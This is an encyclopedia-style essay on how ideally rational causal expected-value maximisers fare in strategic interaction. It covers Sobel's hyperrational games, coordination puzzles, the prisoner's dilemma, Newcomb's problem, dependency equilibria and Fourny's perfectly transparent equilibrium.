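# How ideally rational causal maximisers fare when they interact with one another

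## Perfectly informed causal maximisers and the games they play

A causal maximiser is an agent who always chooses an act with the greatest causal expected value, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the act is to bring each about. Since the 1960s, philosophers and game theorists have argued over what happens when such agents interact, if each is perfectly rational and fully informed about the others. One worry is that they would end up worse off than other agents would in the same circumstances. Another is that in some situations their reasoning would not lead to a definite choice. The philosopher J. Howard Sobel treated these problems most systematically and called the interactions "hyperrational games".

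A small example from Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, is enough to raise the question. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, which they can push or leave alone. Neither can influence what the other does. Both are act-utilitarians, people who always do whatever has the best consequences overall, so they care about the same thing. The value of the resulting state of the world depends on the two choices together:

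| | Poof pushes | Poof refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff refrains** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, Whiff has done the best he could given what Poof did, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. The same is true of Poof. Yet together they get 4 units less than if both had pushed, even though their interests don't conflict. Regan uses "indeterminacy" for cases like this, where everyone can satisfy the act-utilitarian principle in more than one pattern of behaviour and the patterns differ in value. He acknowledges that when both push, which is the best pattern, each agent is also doing the best he can given what the other does, so universal maximising is compatible with the best result but does not guarantee it.

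Regan asked what each of the two should do given what the other in fact does, whatever either of them believes. Sobel asks what they would do if they reasoned perfectly and knew everything relevant about each other. To conclude that they would both push, we need an argument that starts from what causal maximisers care about. Such an argument is surprisingly hard to find, even though the conclusion can seem obvious.

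### Payoffs and causal expected value

Game theorists call a table like the one above a game in strategic form. It lists the players' strategies and each player's payoff for every combination of them. The players choose without knowing one another's moves. When the players' payoffs differ, each cell holds two numbers, with the row player's first.

Payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome, for whatever reason. The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, gives the example of two footballers who have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and none if they go different ways. The payoffs are the same whether each player wants a bonus for winning or cares only about the team, so self-interest cannot explain any difficulty they have in choosing.

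How payoffs relate to choice also matters. Many economists, following Paul Samuelson, define utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that this definition makes it a tautology that agents maximise utility. We could then hardly ask whether maximisers do worse than other people, since anyone who chose differently would only have revealed a different utility function. Sugden instead derives payoffs from a player's preferences in decisions that involve nobody else, and on his account they put no formal constraint on what she does in a game. The dispute about causal maximisers makes sense only on something like his reading.

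Now let r be one of the row player's strategies and c one of the column player's. Write u(r, c) for Row's payoff when the two occur together, and P(c) for the probability Row gives to Column's choosing c. Row's causal expected value for r is

U(r) = Σ P(c) × u(r, c),

where the sum runs over all of Column's strategies. If Whiff thinks it 40 per cent likely that Poof will push, then pushing is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to him and refraining is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so he pushes. The two values are equal when the probability is 3/8. Below that he leaves the button alone.

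The formula is causal because the same P(c) appears whichever r Row is considering. Whiff has no influence on Poof, so the chance that Poof pushes does not vary with Whiff's own act. An agent who treated his own acts as evidence would use P(c | r), the probability of c conditional on his doing r:

V(r) = Σ P(c | r) × u(r, c).

The evidential and causal formulas can disagree. Suppose Whiff believes that he and Poof think alike, so that whichever act he performs, there is a 90 per cent chance that Poof performs it too. He also thinks he is only 10 per cent likely to push. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 conditional on his pushing and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 conditional on his refraining, so he should push by the evidential formula. But the overall probability that Poof pushes is (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18. The causal value of pushing is therefore 1.8, against 4.92 for refraining, so a causal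 maximiser refrains.

Sobel (1975) wrote in *Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers* that utility maximisers "properly conceived" are concerned with how far their possible acts influence outcomes, not with the conditional probabilities of outcomes on acts. His general definition of expected value was more elaborate than the formula above. According to Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, it weights each possible world by the probability that either the world is actual and would remain so if the agent did the act, or it would come about as a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz objects that the causal restriction either makes no difference or leaves weights that add up to less than one, which pulls expected values towards zero. That looks like a real problem for the general definition, but it does not matter here, because the weights P(c) in a game with causally independent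 choices always add up to one.

### Dominance, equilibrium and mixed strategies

Some games spare a player the trouble of guessing. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the other player might do. It then has a higher causal expected value whatever the probabilities are, so a causal maximiser never picks a strictly dominated strategy. (An evidential reasoner might, since for him the probabilities shift with the act.)

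Weak dominance requires only that a strategy never do worse than the alternative and do better in at least one case. Suppose Row's first strategy gives her 3 if Column plays left and 1 if Column plays right, while her second gives her 2 and 1. The first weakly dominates the second. Row chooses it if she thinks there is any chance that Column will play left, but she is indifferent if she is certain that Column will play right. Ordinary players are rarely certain of such things, but hyperrational players may well be, so weak dominance determines their choices less often than one might expect.

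An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In the button game, it is an equilibrium for both players to push and also for both to refrain. Only the outcome worth 10 is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour that outcome over the one worth 6, because it considers only departures by one player at a time, and both players must change strategies to get from 6 to 10.

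A player using a mixed strategy picks an act at random, with fixed probabilities. The usual example is matching pennies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) also uses. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better to switch. But it is an equilibrium for each player to toss a fair coin, since neither can then gain by changing strategy. Once mixed strategies are available, every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium. Whiff and Poof's game gains a third, in which each pushes with probability 3/8. Its average payoff is 3.75, which is lower than in either of the other two.

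Mixed strategies are awkward for causal maximisers because a mixed strategy can tie for best but can never be the only best choice. Its expected value is a weighted average of the values of the acts in the mix, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. In matching pennies, a player who knows that her opponent is tossing a fair coin has no reason to toss one herself, since heads, tails and every mixture of them have the same value for her. Game theorists can still say that the two coin tosses form an equilibrium, but it is less clear why a causal maximiser would play her part in it.

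### What makes a game hyperrational

In Sobel's definition, each of finitely many players has finitely many strategies (before any mixing) and an expected value for every combination of the players' strategies. The players' choices are causally independent. All the players are causal maximisers who know the game, know that the others are rational, and know everything relevant that follows from these facts. In his 1975 paper, Sobel says that a hyperrational community has "no private relevant information".

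This includes common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The higher levels can affect what players do. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both rational and each knows the other is, but Whiff suspects that Poof takes him for a fool who never touches buttons. Whiff will expect Poof to refrain, and so will refrain himself. Common knowledge rules out such suspicions, but on the face of it, it does not settle what Whiff should do. A rational Poof pushes if he thinks it likely enough that Whiff will, and otherwise refrains. Whiff knows this about Poof, and Poof knows that he knows it, but every level of this knowledge is consistent with both players pushing and with both refraining.

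A game resolves for its players if their reasoning leads each of them to a determinate strategy. Because nobody has private information, hyperrational players can follow one another's reasoning, so each will expect the strategies that the others reach. A game can therefore resolve only in an equilibrium. If it resolved anywhere else, at least one player could do better by choosing differently, given what he expects of the others, and so would not be maximising.

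The converse does not hold, and Sobel argued in 1975 that some games with exactly one equilibrium fail to resolve. He thought it likely that a game does resolve if its only equilibrium consists of definite acts, but admitted that he could not explain how the players would reach it. He had earlier suggested that players with weakly dominant strategies could reach such an equilibrium by elimination, but now called this plainly mistaken, because the reasoning assumes from the start that the players can handle the situation. He also conceded that the exact postulates for a community of ideal maximisers were not entirely clear. Some of the disagreement about what hyperrational players would do is disagreement about what the ideal includes.

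Sobel thought that hyperrational games were probably never realised, though people might approach them. He hoped that the problems of ideal players could help to explain real agents and their cultures, and help to justify parts of those cultures, particularly coercive institutions. Most people accept that ordinary human beings need some coercion, but many philosophers have supposed that perfectly good and wise ones would not. If even perfect maximisers could need it, then coercion has uses beyond remedying stupidity and vice. Sobel said that he was not interested in hyperrational games as a way to understand actual games or advise their players. He noticed that critics of the view that rational agents maximise expected value might also find material in his cases, but said that this was not one of his motives.

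### What the players know about each other

Transparency means that each player knows how the others reason and, when that reasoning yields a choice, what they will choose. It is easy to treat a weaker form of transparency as if it were a stronger one, and several arguments in this literature depend on doing so.

The weakest form is knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality. A player can have all of this knowledge and still not know what anyone will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, the second lies under falling rocks and the third is full of cobras. The safe bridge seems the natural choice, but the pursuer can work this out too. The rocks then look better, but she can also work that out, and the same goes for the cobras. Any reason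 for the fugitive to choose a bridge is equally a reason for the pursuer to wait there, so neither can predict the other even though both understand the situation perfectly.

A stronger form is correctly expecting the other player's actual choice. Proofs that rational players end up in equilibrium usually need this kind of assumption as well as rationality, and it is fair to ask what justifies it. Sugden raises the question about the philosopher David Gauthier, who required a rational player to believe that everyone else's expectations reflect her own choice and expectations. Sugden thinks this tacitly assumes that some way of reasoning leads rational players to a unique choice. He compares it to believing in an authoritative book that recommends one strategy to every player in every possible game. If such a book existed and everyone accepted it, its recommendations would have to be equilibria.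 But many games have several equilibria, so many different books could pass this test, and passing it gives none of them authority. This objection seems right. Sobel's definition is more cautious, since his players know each other's choices only where the reasoning yields any.

Correct expectations can also come from sources other than reasoning, and they can lead agents to the worse of two equilibria. In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a review of Regan's book, Sobel (1985) says that agents with a shared aim could come to hold such true beliefs about each other in any of the ways they might settle on the better equilibrium, such as by guessing correctly or being told. If Whiff and Poof each correctly expect the other to refrain, they both refrain and get 6.

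It is a much stronger assumption still that the other player would have expected whatever one did. Poof may correctly expect Whiff to refrain, yet he might have expected the same thing even if Whiff had pushed, in which case pushing would have produced 0. If Poof would have foreseen the push and responded to it, pushing would have produced 10, so Whiff should clearly push and the puzzle disappears.

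Gauthier had argued for something close to this in 1974. He thought that if two players know they would both do best by performing a certain act, and each knows that the other knows it, their decisions would match, so each could treat his own decision as a joint one. Sobel rejected the argument, partly because it would also lead players to cooperate where each has a dominant reason not to, which Gauthier himself did not accept at the time. Sobel's main objection was that a player may treat his decision as joint only if he has reason to think it would influence the other's, and in these games it would not. He granted that in a symmetrical game whatever is maximising for one player is maximising for the other, but denied that one would therefore do whatever the other did. A perfectly rational player will not make a mistake, but he could, and if he did, his partner would still act reasonably,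 having expected him to do the same.

So hyperrational players have full knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality, they have correct expectations wherever reasoning yields them, and no such link connects their choices. Someone who believes that near-identical reasoners are linked in this way will find many of Sobel's results unconvincing. But they are objecting to how Sobel describes the case, and may still agree with him about what causal maximisers would do in the case as described.

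Players who cannot work out what the others will do still need probabilities for their acts. According to the principle of insufficient reason, one should give equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to rank. In Sobel's 1975 use of the principle, Row judges all of Column's strategies equally probable if she knows that he is indifferent between them. The principle seems at first to solve the button game completely. If Whiff gives each of Poof's acts a probability of one half, pushing is worth 5 and refraining is worth 3, so he pushes. Poof does the same, and they get 10.

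A variant that Regan discusses shows how fragile this is. Everything stays the same except that the outcome is worth 5 if Whiff pushes and Poof does not. With equal probabilities, pushing is worth 7.5 to Whiff and refraining is worth 3, while for Poof pushing is worth 5 and refraining 5.5. Whiff pushes, Poof refrains, and they get 5, which is less than they would get in either equilibrium of definite acts. Hyperrational players could not stop there, however. Poof can follow Whiff's calculation, which gives him a reason to expect Whiff to push. He should then no longer treat Whiff's two acts as equally likely, and he should push as well.

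### From Hodgson to Sobel

The debate began in utilitarian ethics. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that truth-telling and promise-keeping would be impossible in a society where everyone was an act-utilitarian and knew that everyone else was too. Piper's *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* restates the argument with some sympathy. Act-utilitarians who reason about the effects of their acts are causal maximisers with unusually generous values, so the challenge was not only about morality. Allan Gibbard had already used an example essentially the same as Whiff and Poof in 1965, as Regan acknowledges, and he later wrote his Harvard dissertation on the subject. Piper describes Gibbard's *Utilitarianisms and Coordination* (1971) as a sophisticated attempt to refute Hodgson. A year later, Sobel's "The Need for Coercion" argued that even hyperrational act-utilitarians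 could need coercion.

In 1975 Gauthier published two papers on the subject. "Coordination" defended ordinary utility maximising against Hodgson, at least for players whose interests coincide. "Reason and Maximization", however, proposed replacing it with what he called constrained maximisation, the policy of an agent who keeps to mutually beneficial cooperation with others who are likewise disposed, even when the agent would gain by breaking it. Sobel's "Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers" replied to the second paper. He continued to work on the subject, and Sobel (1994), *Taking Chances*, gathers the results under the heading "Interacting Causal Maximisers". They include the 1972 essay, a chapter that develops the theory of hyperrational games, and two chapters on repeated dilemmas and backward induction.

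### Two complaints and two comparisons

In his reply to Gauthier, Sobel distinguishes two complaints about maximisers. The first is that they sometimes reach a determinate result that is worse for all of them than another they could have had. The second is that they sometimes reach no determinate result, which Sobel discusses as the "incompleteness" of maximising. A defender can answer the first complaint by saying that each player did the best she could in bad circumstances. This doesn't answer the second, because the theory has not singled out anything for her to do. MacIntosh (1992), in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, later took the second complaint further than Sobel had. He argued that rational agents cannot solve certain coordination problems even when they can communicate freely and have all the relevant information.

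Sobel allowed, at least for the sake of argument, that maximisers might choose to become constrained maximisers because of their problems, but he denied that this shows a defect in maximising. He also admitted the incompleteness but denied that it shows a defect, because constrained maximisers have the same trouble. Without agreements, Gauthier's agents simply maximise. This is an effective reply to Gauthier but a less reassuring defence of maximising, since both theories could be at fault.

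The complaint that maximisers get bad results also needs a point of comparison. The usual one is a pair of other agents playing the same game. Suppose that Whiff and Poof are maximisers who each expect the other to refrain, so both refrain and get 6. Two agents who follow the rule of doing their part in the best joint pattern will both push and get 10. The alternative is to compare maximisers with a single deviant among them. If Whiff follows the rule while Poof takes him for a maximiser who will refrain, Whiff pushes alone and the result is 0. The rule therefore does better than maximising when both players follow it, but worse when only one does. Even if a community would gain if everyone gave up maximising, that alone does not give any single member a reason to give it up.

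How well the deviant does depends on what the others know about him. If Poof knows that Whiff will push regardless of what Poof does, then Poof's best choice is to push, and they get 10. In this game, Whiff benefits from being known as someone who does not maximise. He would not benefit if Poof had a strictly dominant act that was bad for Whiff, because Poof would then perform that act whatever he knew about Whiff.

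## The single prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a strictly dominant act that is bad for the other. In the story behind the name, as Pettit tells it in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, a district attorney holds two prisoners for a crime she cannot prove. She interviews them separately and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves the full term. If both confess, each serves three quarters of it, and if both refuse, each serves a quarter on a lesser charge.

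Refusing counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing as defecting. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. Repetition raises problems of its own, so here Row and Column meet only once.

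Let p be Row's probability that Column will cooperate. The causal expected value of cooperating is 2p, and that of defecting is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defecting is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever p is, so Row doesn't have to predict Column's choice or even know that Column is rational. Two causal maximisers both defect and get 1 each. This is the game's only equilibrium, but both would do better if they both cooperated, which would give them 2 each.

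The dilemma requires the players to want different things, but it doesn't require them to be selfish. Pettit shows this by imagining two perfect altruists, each of whom cares only about how long the other spends in prison. The district attorney can trap them too, by telling each that a confession will shorten the other's sentence. If Row and Column both wanted the largest total payoff, the four outcomes would be worth 4, 3, 3 and 2 to each of them, and cooperating would be the dominant act. With the payoffs as they are, full knowledge of each other does not help them.

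### Who does better than whom

Two cooperators get 2 each and two maximisers get 1 each, so two maximisers would both be better off if they were both cooperators. But neither would gain by changing alone. Against a maximiser, a cooperator gets 0 and a maximiser gets 1. Against a cooperator, a cooperator gets 2 and a maximiser gets 3.

Both comparisons hold at once in a mixed population. Suppose that a share q of people always cooperate and the rest are causal maximisers. They meet at random to play a single game, and nobody can tell which type they are facing. Cooperators then get 2q on average and maximisers get 1 + 2q, so maximisers are always ahead by 1. But the population's average is 1 + q, which rises with the share of cooperators.

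A player who cooperates alone does no better if the other player knows that he will cooperate. If Column knows that Row will cooperate, Column can expect to get 3 by defecting, instead of 1. Gauthier's constrained maximisers protect themselves by cooperating only with each other, so what each does depends on what the other player is like. The arguments below are instead meant to show that two players will cooperate simply because they reason well.

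### "Your decision will parallel mine"

In the 1974 argument that Sobel rejected, Gauthier had each player reason that "your decision will parallel mine". Gauthier was writing about coordination, but others applied the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Lawrence Davis did so in 1977, and in 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the argument its best-known form, under the name "superrationality".

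*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) quotes Hofstadter's starting point: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Row and Column are in the same position and have the same information, so if both are rational, they will reason the same way and, without communicating, either both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1, so rational players cooperate.

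Sobel can accept nearly all of this, including the claim that perfectly rational players in the dilemma will do the same thing. He rejects the step from "we will do the same thing" to "if I cooperated, so would he".

Suppose first that reason recommends defecting. Column works this out, expects Row to defect, and defects himself. If Row had cooperated by mistake, Column would still have defected, because he had no reason to expect the mistake and it could not have affected his choice. Row would have got 0, so the outcome worth 2 was not available to her.

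Now suppose that reason recommends cooperating. Column expects Row to cooperate, and so cooperates. If Row had defected, Column would still have cooperated, for the same reasons as before, and Row would have got 3. Row would therefore have done better by defecting, which means that cooperating was not maximising. Only the first supposition is consistent with both players being causal maximisers.

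A defender of Hofstadter might object that any reasoning that led Row to defect would have led Column to defect too. That is true, but it concerns a change in which act is rational, and Row has no power over that. When she asks what would happen if she defected, she is asking about a change in her act, with the game and the standards of rationality held fixed. Hofstadter compares a world where cooperation is rational with one where defection is rational, and treats this as a comparison between her two acts.

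The reply is harder to defend when the players share more than their rationality. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in another half of the universe who does whatever he does. If he threw stones, a real double "could not fail to" throw them too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's act. He admits that it isn't true causation but thinks it works just as well for getting things done. For example, he could have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here.

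Leslie's case depends heavily on the condition that he "really was" a double. Row and Column are alike because neither makes mistakes, so a mistake by Row would end the likeness, whereas Leslie's pair would make the same mistakes. Sobel's example, in which one player makes an error that the other doesn't copy, therefore doesn't settle Leslie's case. A causal maximiser can still say that her throw doesn't cause the double's, and that she should choose by results. But this relies on the general claim that only effects matter, which Leslie denies.

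### When the dilemma is a Newcomb problem

Philosophers have mostly debated this claim using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You face a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million or nothing, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that you would leave the thousand. Causal maximisers take both boxes, because doing so gets them a thousand more whatever he did. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always find a million in it, so the evidential formula favours taking only that box.

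Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. He starts from Newcomb's problem and removes its inessential features. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on some process that could have served as the basis for one. A good process would be to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and watch what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice. Suppose you get a million if and only if your fellow prisoner leaves his thousand, and he gets a million if and only if you leave yours. This is a prisoner's dilemma, or as Lewis puts it, two Newcomb problems side by side.

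The other prisoner may be a poor replica. Lewis works out how good he has to be before the causal and evidential formulas disagree. In the game above, let a be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and b the probability that he defects given that she does. The evidential value of cooperating is 2a. That of defecting is 3(1 − b) + b, which comes to 3 − 2b. Cooperating has the higher value when

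(a + b)/2 > 3/4.

So Row must think that Column is more than 75 per cent reliable, on average, as a guide to her own choice. If she puts both figures at 90 per cent, cooperating has an evidential value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Lewis's general threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is what a player gains by defecting divided by what she gains from the other's cooperation. Here r is 1/2. If the two gains are a thousand and a million dollars, r is 0.001 and the threshold drops to 50.05 per cent, so a slight resemblance between two people is enough. Lewis would defect however closely the two prisoners resembled each other, because each is betrayed or not regardless of what he does.

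Sobel replied in 1985 with "Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem". Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports that Sobel accepted that many particular dilemmas satisfy the structural requirements of both problems, but questioned whether they all do. Some may not, because if Row regards Column's choice as no evidence about her own, a and b average one half and she should defect by both formulas. Lewis had noticed such cases and said that they involve no clash between conceptions of rationality, but that one might still legitimately call them versions of Newcomb's problem. To that extent the disagreement is about a label. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, later argued that the converse fails as well. Newcomb's problem is a dilemma only if the predictor also prefers correctly predicting one box to correctly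 predicting two, which he does not if he cares only about being right.

If the players are hyperrational, Row knows that Column will defect, so she gives his defecting a probability of 1. That probability stays at 1 conditional on any act of hers that she hasn't ruled out completely. Then a is 0, b is 1, and their average is one half, well below the threshold, so defecting is also the right choice by the evidential formula. By Lewis's test, the fully informed dilemma involves no clash, even though the two players are perfect replicas as reasoners.

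The clash returns only if Row is unsure what Column will do but confident that he will do the same as she does. Hofstadter's player is in this position. She knows that there is one rational answer but not yet what it is, so a and b are both 1, and cooperating comes out at 2 and defecting at 1. Someone halfway through deliberating can be in this state, but a hyperrational player cannot end in it, because she knows which act is dominant.

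### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem taunt those who take two by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of cooperators, who get 2 each, could ask the same of a pair of maximisers, who get 1 each. Lewis answered for those who take both boxes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He said that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million there when they chose.

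A maximiser in the dilemma can give the same answer. Her partner was going to defect, so her options were worth 0 and 1, and she took the 1. The cooperator's partner was going to cooperate, so her options were worth 2 and 3, and she took the 2. The cooperator ended up with more because she had better options, not because she chose better among them. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer reaches the related conclusion that the symptom of rationality is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth. By that standard a defector does well, since defecting makes her 1 richer than cooperating would have, whatever her partner does.

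Lewis did not think that his answer should convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and reluctantly concluded that they could not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will reward whichever act is irrational by the evidential formula, and the chooser believes him. If taking one box is the irrational act, she expects to find the million if she takes one box, which gives that act the highest evidential value and makes it rational. The same reasoning applies if taking both is the irrational act. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, and there is no million to break the tie. So the announcement contradicts itself in every case. Evidential reasoners can be unlucky, but unlike causal maximisers, they can't knowingly choose an act that they expect, in the evidential sense,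 to leave them poorer than the alternative would.

Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches doesn't settle the debate over causal decision theory. In a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31 per cent towards taking one.

Lewis's answer about reserved riches is less satisfying in the dilemma than in Newcomb's problem, where a third party has arranged for one kind of person to do badly. In the dilemma, each maximiser has only poor options because the other is a maximiser, and each makes the other's position worse. When Row defects, Row gains 1 and Column loses 2. On this answer, neither player chose badly, but together they have nobody else to blame for doing poorly. Whether this counts against causal maximising depends on whether a theory of individual choice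 should be judged by what happens when everybody follows it.

### Dependency equilibria

Some theorists try to justify cooperation while accepting that the choices are causally independent. One is the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who by his own account had been "a fervent defender" of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he nevertheless tried to show that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, have since developed the theory for any finite number of players.

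Game theorists seldom defend the assumption that, in a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the others' choices as probabilistically independent of her own. This is supposed to follow from the choices being causally independent. Spohn and colleagues call this inference a fallacy, because two things can be correlated through a common cause even if neither affects the other. The two prisoners may have come to think alike over a long career of crime together, so their choices may be correlated even after the police separate them.

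The theory therefore works with a single probability distribution over pairs of acts. Such a distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that has a positive probability in it also has the highest value for that player by the evidential formula. Here is one for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Row defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

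If Row cooperates, the probability that Column does too is 3/4, so cooperating is worth 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If she defects, the probability that he cooperates is 1/4, so defecting is worth 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4, which is also 1.5. Neither act is better for her, and the same is true for Column.

This is one member of a family indexed by x, the probability that each player cooperates. The probability that Column cooperates is (1 + x)/2 given that Row cooperates and x/2 given that she defects, so both her acts are worth 1 + x. When x is 0, the result is the ordinary equilibrium in which both defect. As x approaches 1, the players become certain to cooperate and their payoffs approach 2. In between, the average reliability of each player as a guide to the other is always 3/4, which is Lewis's threshold, as the two acts' being tied requires.

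In the limiting case where Row is certain to cooperate, ordinary probability theory doesn't define the chance of anything given that she defects. Spohn and colleagues get round this by using limits, or probabilities that remain defined conditional on events of probability zero. Mutual cooperation then counts as an equilibrium as long as Column's probability of cooperating, given that Row defects, is no more than one half. This condition is undemanding because Row need not think of Column as her mirror image. She need only take her own defection as a sign that he is at least as likely to defect as to cooperate.

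Spohn and colleagues also prove that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. They take this to remove the apparent conflict between individual rationality and the common good. But it shows only that the good outcome is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, so they need a further rule, that players choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, to make cooperation a requirement. The concept also allows some odd equilibria. In Whiff and Poof's button game, it is a dependency equilibrium for each to be certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever he does. They then get 0 every time, and neither act looks better than the other.

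A causal maximiser will object to the formula. In the table above, the overall probability that Column cooperates is one half, so cooperating has a causal expected value of 1 and defecting has 2. Even if Column were certain to cooperate, defecting would be worth 3 and cooperating 2. If Row is a causal maximiser, she can accept every probability in the distribution and the common-cause account as well. The prisoners' shared past explains why their choices go together, but Row can't change that past, so her choice now has no effect on Column's.

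Some economists describe reasoning like Row's as "magical thinking", the mistaken belief that one's choice influences the other player. Spohn and colleagues are right to reject this diagnosis, since their players don't believe this. But a player without this mistaken belief can still lack a reason to act on the correlation. A commenter on *Conditions for superrationality motivated cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with Alice and Bob, who both cooperate because each thinks that their decisions depend on each other. Their shared belief doesn't make the decisions dependent, so if Alice changed her mind and defected, Bob would still cooperate.

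Spohn and colleagues give a deeper answer. In their model, the correlation is between the players' "mental set-ups", their beliefs and desires as they face the decision. A fixed rule of rationality leads from each set-up to an act. They ask whether a player could be content with her part in the whole pattern. She is not content if some set-up she might have had would have given her more. This is a sensible way to evaluate what sort of person to be, given that others tend to be similar, but it is harder to see how it guides somebody who already has one of the set-ups and knows which. Spohn and colleagues admit that a player is aware of her own set-up, but deny that this awareness is ordinary information for her to reason from. A hyperrational player can hardly agree, since she uses everything relevant that she knows. Once she takes her own state into account, the remaining correlation concerns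 only how things might have been.

They say they need not take sides between causal and evidential decision theory, because the common cause explains the linked beliefs causally. This seems to claim too much. The explanation shows that a causal theorist can consistently hold such beliefs, but those beliefs lead her to cooperate only if she maximises by the evidential formula, which a causal maximiser doesn't do.

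### Perfect prediction

Fourny, a computer scientist, keeps causal independence too, but changes the assumption about what would have happened if a player had acted differently. His "perfectly transparent equilibrium" assumes that in all possible worlds, not just the actual one, players are rational and know one another's strategies. So if Row had chosen differently, Column would have known it. The method extends Hofstadter's argument to games in which the players' positions differ. It eliminates outcomes in rounds, and covers games with definite acts and no tied payoffs.

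In the first round of elimination, each player considers what she can guarantee herself. Row is sure of at least 1 if she defects but only 0 if she cooperates. She therefore could not knowingly and rationally bring about the outcome in which she cooperates and Column defects, since it gives her 0. We eliminate that outcome and, by the same reasoning for Column, the one in which he cooperates and she defects. A causal maximiser accepts this reasoning.

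In the second round, Row takes these eliminations as established. If she had cooperated, she would still have been rational and known the outcome. That outcome could not have been the one worth 0 to her, because she would then have been irrational. So Column would have cooperated and she would have got 2. Mutual defection gives her only 1, so it is irrational and is also eliminated, which leaves only mutual cooperation. Fourny then checks that mutual cooperation is stable. If Row had defected, Column would have known and would have defected too, giving her 1 instead of 2.

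Sobel denied both assumptions almost word for word in a reply to Gauthier written more than forty years earlier. Row could make a mistake, so she is not rational in all possible worlds, and it is "no part of our idealizing assumptions" that Column would expect whatever she did. Without these assumptions, the second round fails. If Row had cooperated, she would have made a mistake, Column would not have foreseen it, and the outcome would have been the one that Fourny had crossed out. The first round shows that two rational players will never end up there, but not that Row would have avoided it if she had cooperated.

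Fourny stresses that his theory is not evidential. Like causal theorists, he asks what would happen if Row cooperated. He rejects only their assumption that anything a free choice does not causally affect would have been the same had the choice been different. He argues that dependence without causation is a respectable idea, and gives measurements on entangled particles as an example. Causal theorists can reply with Lewis's distinction between ordinary counterfactuals and "back-tracking" ones, where we suppose an act to have been different and then reason back to what must have been different beforehand. "If Row had defected, Column would have foreseen it" looks like a back-tracking counterfactual, since Column's expectation would have been different because Row would have been a different sort of reasoner all along. Lewis held that only ordinary counterfactuals should guide choice. Fourny's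 theory in effect uses back-tracking ones instead, and the dilemma itself does not settle which kind should guide choice.

When a perfectly transparent equilibrium exists, it is unique and Pareto-optimal, so it avoids the problem of multiple equilibria that Spohn and colleagues face. In about 205 million random games with two players and three strategies each, Fourny found that it existed more often than a unique Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, however closely the players' interests aligned. But some games have no such equilibrium, and players who rely on it then have no answer, which is also a complaint about causal maximisers.

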